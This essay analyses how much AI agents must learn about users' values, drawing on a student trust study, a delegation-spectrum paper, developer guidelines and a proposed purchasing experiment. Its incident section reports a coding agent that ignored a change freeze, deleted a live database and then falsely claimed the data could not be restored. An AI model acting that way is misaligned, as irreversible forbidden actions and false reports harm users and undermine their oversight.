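In the student study, *Assistant or Actor?*, twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

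| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing a professor | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning two days | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All twenty students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest aspect of the email, though they knew the message went to a test account. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and that irreversibility combined with visibility to others seems to matter more.

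But the study's own design also classes the submission check as irreversible, and students gave that task the lowest score for wanting to be asked. In that task, though, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before handing it in. Students seem to have minded the agent taking the final step itself. They also thought the agent had done worst on the email, which may have lowered their trust.

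The researchers acknowledge that the design can't separate these explanations. The email differed from the submission check in several ways, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. They call for a study that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding stakes constant.

The internship task is the most useful for studying values because it depended on the student's own preferences. People trusted the agent most on this task and felt little need to approve what it did, apparently because it only gave advice. So how much people want to supervise an agent is a bad guide to how much it must know about their values.

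One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Seeing the draft would have helped the student work out what the email should say, and no question at the start could have got that answer.

### A proposed scale of delegation

*Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper by five researchers at Spotify, takes this problem into account. It places decisions on a "delegation spectrum", from those an agent can make alone to those a person should make. The placement depends on stakes and reversibility, which the paper treats as one factor, and on how well someone can state her preferences in advance and how easily a machine can check the result. Reordering printer paper is low-stakes and reversible, and both the preferences and the result are easy to specify and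 check. Someone choosing a dress for a wedding may discover what she wants only by looking at dresses.

The first factor adds to the four properties, because an agent can't elicit a preference that its principal hasn't formed. But the paper offers the spectrum as a heuristic and doesn't test it, and its examples don't quite follow the rule that higher stakes call for less delegation. It rates a health-insurance plan as high-stakes and a morning news briefing as low-stakes, and rates both "medium" on the other two factors. Yet it recommends slightly more delegation for the insurance plan.

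Separating stakes from reversibility might explain some of this. A family with the wrong insurance can often switch at the next enrolment period, whereas a tactless birthday message does little harm but can't be taken back. An agent needs to ask more careful questions about the insurance and earlier ones about the message, but it can't work out which a task needs from a single score. The spectrum also leaves out task length and breadth, although planning a honeymoon, one of its examples, is much broader than ordering paper.

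### When agents delete data

The best-known failures of agents involve irreversible actions, but they don't seem to come from ignorance of anyone's values. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, which was false.

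Lemkin had already told the agent everything it needed to know about his wishes. Knowing more about his values, such as how he weighed speed against tidiness, would have made no difference. A system that followed the instruction, or one that gave the agent no power to delete live data, would have helped. The agent also made a factual error about whether the deletion was reversible.

Later that year, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that he had asked its agent to clear a project's temporary files and that it had wiped an entire drive. Here nobody had forbidden the deletion, but it is obvious that he wanted to keep the rest of his files. The agent apparently aimed a command at the wrong folder, which is a failure of skill.

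Two cases can't show how common each cause is, and they are a biased sample, because a wiped drive makes the news when anyone can see it's a disaster. If Ana told an agent to clear out her old files and it deleted the only recording of her mother's voice, which had a meaningless file name, the agent would have followed her instruction and few people would ever hear about the loss. Failures that come from not knowing someone's particular values are likely to go unreported in the same way.

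### What developers tell their models

Developers' instructions mostly concern when an agent should check with someone. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but ambiguity is a property of the request, not one of the four dimensions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting for an answer can hold up a long task, it suggests that Claude keep working in the meantime and make choices that people can reverse.

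Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, an agent should act within a scope agreed with the user. The scope can cover which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects the user accepts, when the agent must consult her and how long it may run. Anthropic's rule centres on reversibility, while OpenAI's also deals with length and, through side effects, breadth.

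Both approaches would have required Lemkin's agent to stop, but neither specifies how much an agent must know about someone before it starts. An agent that asks "Shall I delete these 400 files?" follows the rule about destructive actions, but Ana can't give a useful answer unless the agent also knows which files she might care about and points them out.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the four properties separately and measures how much an agent has to learn about its principal's values. An experiment could do this with an agent that buys things the participants will really receive. Giving each property two settings would produce sixteen combinations.

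| Property | First setting | Second setting | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 5 purchases | 50 purchases of the same kind | Total stakes |
| Breadth | 3 things at issue | 12 things at issue | Total stakes and number of options |
| Stakes | €20 between best and worst result | €200 | The trade-offs involved |
| Reversibility | Full refund | No refund | The goods and prices |

Every agent would start with the same facts about the goods and no information about the participant. It would ask neutrally worded questions about preferences, one at a time, and after each answer the researchers would record what it would buy. They would count the questions it needed before its choices came close enough to the participant's own, so the count wouldn't depend on how inclined the agent was to ask. They would count questions about facts, access and permission separately.

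The participants should make their own choices before they see the agent's, because people readily adopt an agent's suggestion. The researchers would also have to define "close enough" both as a fixed sum and as a share of the stakes, because higher stakes require more exact knowledge only under the first definition.

A participant who returns a purchase for a refund is also giving the agent an answer, so the researchers should count returns along with questions and note which came before the purchase. If participants without refunds gave the same total number of answers but gave them earlier, irreversibility would have changed only the timing. Another group could make 50 purchases that included several new kinds of decision, to separate the effect of length from that of novelty.

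Researchers could run a first version cheaply with simulated users whose trade-off weights they set themselves. The household tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues already counted the questions asked and the preferences satisfied this way, but they compared methods of asking rather than kinds of task. Researchers would still need real participants, because the effect of stakes depends heavily on how people's mistakes change when more money is involved, and a simulation only reproduces its designers' assumptions about that.
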